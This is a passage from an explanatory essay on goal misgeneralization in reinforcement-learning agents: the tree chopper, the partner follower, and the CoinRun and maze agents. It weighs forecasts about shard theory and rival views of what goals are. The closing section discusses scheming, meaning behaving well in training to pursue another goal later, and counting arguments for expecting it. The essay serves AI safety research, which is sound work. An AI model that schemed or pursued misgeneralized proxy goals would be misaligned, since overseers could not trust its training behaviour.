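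In Tree Gridworld, the agent earns a point for each tree it chops and keeps learning without resets. The fewer trees remain, the more slowly they grow back. With nine trees left, the chance of a new one is about 29% per step, but with none left it is one in a million. As the agent became good at chopping, it cleared the grid and earned almost nothing for a long time. It eventually learned to mostly stop chopping when six or fewer trees remained. The agent's mistake was chopping the trees too fast, so the case has little bearing on whether agents pursue the wrong object.

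The third agent comes from the Cultural General Intelligence Team's *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022). It moves through a three-dimensional world with obstacles and has to visit randomly placed coloured spheres in a hidden order that repeats. It gains a point for each correct sphere and loses a point for each wrong one. With five spheres, a random guess at the order has a 1 in 12 chance of being right. In training, an expert partner showed a correct order and sometimes left partway through the episode.

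In *Goal Misgeneralization*, the experimenters replaced the expert that the agent had followed in training with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed the anti-expert and scored far worse than an agent moving at random, even though its observations included the points it was losing. The expert had always been right in training, so the agent never had a reason to learn to stop following its partner.

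The table applies the six tests to these agents, as far as the experiments allow.

| Change | Shield collector | Tree chopper | Partner follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward moved | Keeps collecting shields when they no longer help | Does not apply, since trees are the reward | Follows the partner to the wrong spheres |
| Start moved past the target | No separate test, but a fixed direction would reach the edge within 13 moves | No separate test, but a fixed direction would reach the edge within 9 moves | No separate test, but the route is a loop, so the agent has to turn back |
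| End point removed | No test | No test of where the agent goes | Repeats the route after the partner leaves |
| Forced detour | No walls | No walls | Gets around obstacles |
| Usual route blocked | No test | No test | No test |
| Controls swapped | No test | No test | Gets stuck when its view is upside down, the nearest equivalent |

The grid has no walls, so the shield collector could be using a homing rule. The evidence for a target is much stronger for the partner follower. A closed loop includes as much movement left as right, so an agent with only a directional bias could not complete it. The obstacles sometimes require long detours, and the agent has to jump or crouch to get past some of them. The agent gets stuck when its view is inverted, but this is only weak evidence against a target.

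The agent's target is less clear. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes the goal as "follow the red agent", while *Goal Misgeneralization* describes it as imitating a demonstration. The second description fits better, because the agent continues along the demonstrated route when it no longer has a partner to follow. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* also reports that the agent consistently chose the order its partner had shown over the equally rewarding reverse order, which a preference for company alone wouldn't explain.

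### Mixtures of goals

The shield collector still ate some apples, and some of the agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained had no clear preference. Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, found that such mixed behaviour was the norm in their simple environment, and often couldn't explain why an agent pursued one goal over another. They propose that subtle features of the environment determine which goal an agent pursues, an effect they call implicit goal conditioning.

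Averages over many levels can't show whether a maze's layout determines which object the agent pursues. An agent that reaches the gem in 60% of mazes might choose at random each time, or it might always go to the nearer object, which is the gem in 60% of them. Running the agent many times in the same maze would help distinguish these explanations. If it nearly always makes the same choice in a given maze but different choices in different mazes, something in the layout determines its choice. An experimenter could then move one object or wall at a time to find out which feature matters.

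## Forecasts and arguments about whether these agents have goals

Some of the disagreement about these agents is over what counts as a goal, and more experiments alone can't settle that. Advance predictions help because they show what a theory implies before anyone can fit it to the results. *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, which Turner wrote as TurnTrout in early 2023, asked readers to make predictions about the 5×5 agent before the group published its findings. The group's members had already recorded their own predictions, and Turner promised to share the results whether or not they were impressive.

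### What readers had to predict

Readers knew how the mouse agent had been trained and that it reliably found the cheese in training. They predicted what it would do when the cheese was elsewhere, which features of a maze would matter, and how the network might work. They also gave probabilities for statements about the network, for example that experimenters could steer the mouse to chosen squares by editing a small share of the activations. Others were that the network planned for a single objective, that it had several goals that different situations activate, or that it did something stranger than either.

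Most readers expected the mouse to head for the top right and turn aside for cheese that was close enough, but they disagreed about the mechanism.

One reader proposed that the network finds routes by local diffusion, with information spreading outwards from the cheese and the mouse as the network gradually combines details of nearby passages into a coarser map of what connects to what. The reader expected this to work less well when the cheese was below or to the left of the mouse, because training seldom required such moves. Beyond some distance, the network would fall back on a simpler rule of going to the corner. Nobody has traced the maze network's route-finding closely enough to check this. The Sokoban networks that extend paths square by square from boxes and targets do something similar, but they have memory and make repeated passes through their layers.

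Another reader suggested that the network divides the maze into patches, works out which points on each patch's edge connect to each other, and merges the patches into larger ones. This method would find complete routes. The suggestion is also untested.

A third suggestion was that some filters push the mouse away from the bottom-left corner and others pull it towards the top right, both by making "up" and "right" more probable. Other filters would detect obstacles and make blocked moves less probable. This prediction nearly describes an obstacle-aware bias. It explains the mouse's behaviour poorly on its own, because the mouse finds its way out of dead ends that run up or right, and a mouse controlled by a related network went left at a junction where left led to the corner. The pull towards the corner may still be part of the mechanism.

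A fourth reader expected that in large mazes the mouse would go to the top-right region first and only then look for the cheese. This reader was 75% confident that the mouse would find cheese in the top-left and bottom-right corners of very large mazes less than a third of the time. Betley's tests support this prediction for the bottom-right corner. The reader was equally confident that no edit to under 10% of the activations would send the mouse to those corners a third of the time. The group's rough guesses about its own edits suggest that this second prediction was wrong for the top-left corner but correct for the bottom-right one, although the guesses weren't specifically about the largest mazes.

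### How the probabilities fared

Five readers gave probabilities between 1% and 40% that changing 0.01% of the activations would be enough to steer the agent in at least 75% of random mazes. The edit to channel 55 changed only about 0.003% of the layer's activations and often worked, but Mini and colleagues never measured whether it met the 75% standard. They showed the first three mazes they generated at random, and the agent was hard to steer in one of them.

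The question about goals produced the widest disagreement. The table gives each reader's probabilities, with the mechanism or behaviour they expected.

| Reader's expectation | Single objective | Several contextual goals | Something stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local diffusion plus simpler rules | 0.5% | No figure | 99% |
| Merging patches | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Filters that push towards the corner | 10% | 60% | 30% |
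| Direct path to the corner, then nearby cheese | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Working backwards from the cheese | 80% | 15% | 5% |

As most of these readers expected, Mini and colleagues concluded that the network had not learned a single misgeneralized goal. But the question didn't have a clear enough answer to score the forecasts. The reader who gave an 80% chance of a single objective also gave an 85% chance that the group would find two sub-policies, one for the cheese and one for the corner. Those figures imply at least a 65% chance of both, so this reader evidently thought that one objective could govern two sub-policies.

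### What a forecast shows about the reasoning behind it

A correct forecast supports a theory only if the outcome was less probable under rival theories. Readers with quite different mechanisms in mind all expected the mouse to head for the corner, so the fact that it did is little evidence for any one mechanism over the others.

Two readers expected a threshold distance beyond which the mouse would ignore the cheese, and one of them suggested about five squares. Peli Grietzer and Turner found that the effects of distance looked fairly smooth. But averages over many mazes would look smooth even if each maze had its own threshold, so this is only moderate evidence against a threshold.

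A forecast can be wrong even when the idea behind it is right. One reader was 92% confident that a shorter path from the cheese to the corner would make the mouse more likely to get the cheese, with the other distances held constant. In the regression on six distances, the coefficient was +1.142, the opposite sign from the one the reader predicted. The likely cause is that the distances are correlated, since the same distance had the expected sign when it was used alone. The reader was still right that cheese near the corner attracts the mouse more.

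The evidence for the group's own best-known forecast now looks weaker than it did at first. The only behavioural experiment Turner proposed before the project was to test whether straight-line distance to the cheese mattered after controlling for path length. Mini and colleagues initially reported that it did, and counted this as a success for Turner's theory. After a second batch of mazes failed to clearly confirm the effect, Turner wished the first report had not made it a headline result. Turner also had a hunch about the most striking result, which came from editing channel 55, but did not record a prediction before trying the edit.

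A commenter on TurnTrout's post suggested recording two forecasts, one in case an assumption holds and one in case it doesn't. Otherwise, a forecaster who is wrong can blame some minor assumption and keep the one they care about. Paired forecasts would have helped with the directional-bias interpretation. Someone could have written, "If the mouse senses only adjacent walls, it will get stuck in long dead ends to the right," and the plots would have counted directly against that assumption.

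In the post, the group also asked how often the actor's preferred move would lead to the position the critic valued most. The answer would show whether the maze agent's actor and critic conflict in the same way as the CoinRun agent's. The group mentioned working on this but gave no figure with its main results.

### A goal as a description of behaviour

Langosco and colleagues judge an agent's goal by its behaviour, so "move right" can count as a goal if it describes the agent well. They use "goals" to mean optimizing behaviour in general, not particular states that the agent has to reach.

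In a 2023 forum discussion, critics argued that "misgeneralization" was misleading because it suggests that a system learned one goal and extended it wrongly, when the system may have had a mixture of goals that happened to balance out in training. A defender replied that the word refers to the goal that best models the system's behaviour, regardless of what is inside the system. The defender compared the CoinRun agent to an image classifier that learns to recognize snow instead of huskies, an error people would explain without referring to what the classifier wants.

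One of the paper's authors admitted in the same discussion that the definition has many flaws. For example, a reward function covers only the states of the game, while an agent's inner goal might concern things outside the game. The author knew of no definition without similarly serious flaws.

This view is useful for reporting what happened, but it makes few predictions because an observer can choose the description after seeing the behaviour. It becomes testable if the observer chooses a description based on some levels and uses it to predict behaviour on others. "Go to the top-right corner" predicts the behaviour well in many new mazes but fails in the maze from seed 0.

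### Goals as learned responses

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope defend a view they call goal reductionism. They argue that a trained system learns many responses that different situations activate, and that describing its goals is a way of grouping the resulting patterns of behaviour. They hold that there is no further fact about what its goals are. They contrast this with goal realism, the view that a goal is a separate component that explains the behaviour.

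They add that even an explicit objective inside a system need not be the system's goal. Their example is a hospital planner that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, it might pick one in which the staff keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. The planner would be exploiting quirks of the classifier, not scheming to prevent lawsuits. In a related case, the CoinRun critic's estimates peaked at the end wall but did not determine where the agent went.

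Reductionism differs from the bias reading. The mouse's learned responses could include finding a route to a corner, and a reductionist could call that corner a navigational target. But a reductionist would say that once the mouse's behaviour in every possible maze is known, there is no further question of whether it "really" wants the corner.

One reply was that a goal can describe behavior far more compactly than a list of responses. Saying that a chess program "is trying to win" predicts many of its moves across countless situations. Similarly, "it goes to the corner" is much shorter than a list of the mouse's moves in thousands of mazes, and it also covers new mazes. Another reply was that interpretability tools might eventually detect internal goals, which would make claims about them testable, contrary to what Belrose and Pope suggest. The Sokoban experiments support this reply, because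 editing a network's internal plan changed its route in the way the edited plan implied.

### Several tendencies that depend on context

Turner and Peli Grietzer's group worked from shard theory, which holds that training produces several tendencies, called shards, and that each is stronger in situations like those where it earned reward. Turner and Grietzer describe the maze network's decisions as made by coalitions of simple parts whose "voting-power varies based on context".

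In training, when the mouse clearly moved towards the cheese, the cheese was nearly always close to both the mouse and the top-right corner. Shard theory therefore predicts that each kind of closeness will separately make the mouse more likely to choose the cheese. This is the most specific prediction any of the three views makes about decision squares. The regression supports it for path length and the cheese's distance from the corner.

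Turner draws a stronger conclusion from the 5×5 agent, rejecting the view that training selects only for reward and that inductive biases only break ties. On that view, the agent should always go to the cheese, because going to the corner often missed it even in training. This argument doesn't work as it stands, because running to the corner region and then taking nearby cheese also earns full reward in training. Another commenter doubted that anyone holds the view Turner was attacking, since it would favour networks that memorize their training data.

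In a separate exchange, a critic pointed out that a policy influenced by several factors can still be optimal for some reward function. Turner agreed but replied that almost any behaviour can be explained that way afterwards. He argued that an agent with a reward function picked at random from those that fit the training levels would be unlikely to go to the corner, whereas he had predicted that the agent would go there. Another participant objected that words like "motivations" were too vague to show whether shard theory was right, and that a shard might be an agent with a utility function that only some contexts activate.

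Peli Grietzer and Turner suspect that the agent's priorities also change as it moves through a single maze. Such changes would be visible in plots of the preferred move on every square, but not in statistics from decision squares. An agent with fixed, discounted values for the cheese and the corner should never start down a side branch towards the cheese and then prefer to turn back. If the plotted moves on such branches regularly reversed before reaching the cheese, that simple model would be wrong.

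### What each view predicts

The table applies each view's reasoning to the main tests. Most entries are inferred from the views and are not forecasts their holders made.

| Test | Goal as description | Learned responses | Context-dependent tendencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| End wall of CoinRun opened | No prediction. Going through makes "move right" the better description | The agent probably goes through, because training rewarded going right and never rewarded stopping | Depends on whether the wall or open space to the right has the stronger pull |
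| Forced detours in a maze | No prediction. Success makes "go to the corner" the better description | The agent copes in mazes like those in training | The agent copes if the tendency to seek the corner can find routes |
| Decision squares | No prediction until someone specifies a goal | Choices depend on resemblance to training, but no particular distance stands out | Cheese close to the mouse or the corner is more attractive |

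The agent went through the wall every time, which fits the learned-response view best but doesn't contradict the other two. The detours are strong evidence against a simple directional bias, but they don't help decide among the three views, because all three are compatible with the mouse having a navigational target.

### Whether stronger agents would fit goals better

A commenter on the post by Peli Grietzer and Turner thought the maze agent was too weak to support general conclusions. The commenter expected that as agents improve, describing them as pursuing a goal will become simpler and more accurate than describing them as a collection of shards, and that this will happen at or even below human-level ability. A larger network with more training might learn an explicit path-finding algorithm.

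Turner replied that the network was already strong for its task. A network with a quarter as many channels per layer also learned to get the cheese every time. Even the agent trained with cheese in a 15×15 region sometimes went to the corner instead. Turner thought a convolutional network was very unlikely to learn explicit search unless its design changed considerably. The later Sokoban results show that reinforcement learning can produce search in a convolutional network with memory. This supports the commenter's general expectation, but is also mostly consistent with Turner's view that search would probably require a different design.

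The two also discussed a bet on DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and uses that model to train an actor. The commenter offered even odds that it would find the cheese in over 90% of test mazes and gave a 20% chance that it would do so in over 99%. Turner would have been somewhat surprised by the first result and very surprised by the second. Nobody seems to have run the experiment. A high score would show that the agent had learned to seek cheese, but it would be weaker evidence against shards in general, because Turner thinks an agent made of shards can still choose actions by their expected consequences.

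The commenter also suggested training an agent with cheese in either the top-right or the bottom-right region, and predicted that it would find cheese elsewhere well over 69% of the time. When asked where such an agent would go if it missed the cheese, Turner leaned towards the view that it would have learned to go right in general, and would end up far to the right and either high or low, rather than having learned a separate attraction to each corner. Test mazes that require long detours to the left would help to distinguish these possibilities, since a general preference for going right would often leave the mouse in a dead end.

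### Whether CoinRun is evidence about scheming

Scheming means behaving well in training in order to pursue some other goal later. One argument for expecting it, the counting argument, is that many different goals would lead a system to behave well in training, so the intended goal is unlikely to be the one it learns. Belrose and Pope reject this argument because a similar one would imply that neural networks nearly always memorize their training data and fail on new data.

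After the release of GPT-5 in 2025, CoinRun came up in a forum exchange about this argument. One participant noted that moving the coin in about 2% of levels had "fixed the problem", even though astronomically many strange policies would also have fit the training levels. The participant concluded that counting the possible policies is a poor guide to what a network learns. An opponent answered that unwanted policies would still be more probable overall, even after giving simpler policies more weight.

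Another participant replied that CoinRun policies are far from capable of scheming. A capable schemer would give the right answers in training whatever its goal was, so every goal would fit the training data. The same participant agreed that counting arguments provide negligible evidence of danger if such scheming is impossible for other reasons. The first participant then acknowledged having assumed that networks favour rules that are quick to compute, which would count against deception because it takes extra computation.

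The reply is right about scheming, because an agent that sees only the current screen and has no memory can't plan to behave differently after training. The CoinRun result is better evidence about ordinary generalization, but "fixed" overstates it, because the agents still missed some coins.
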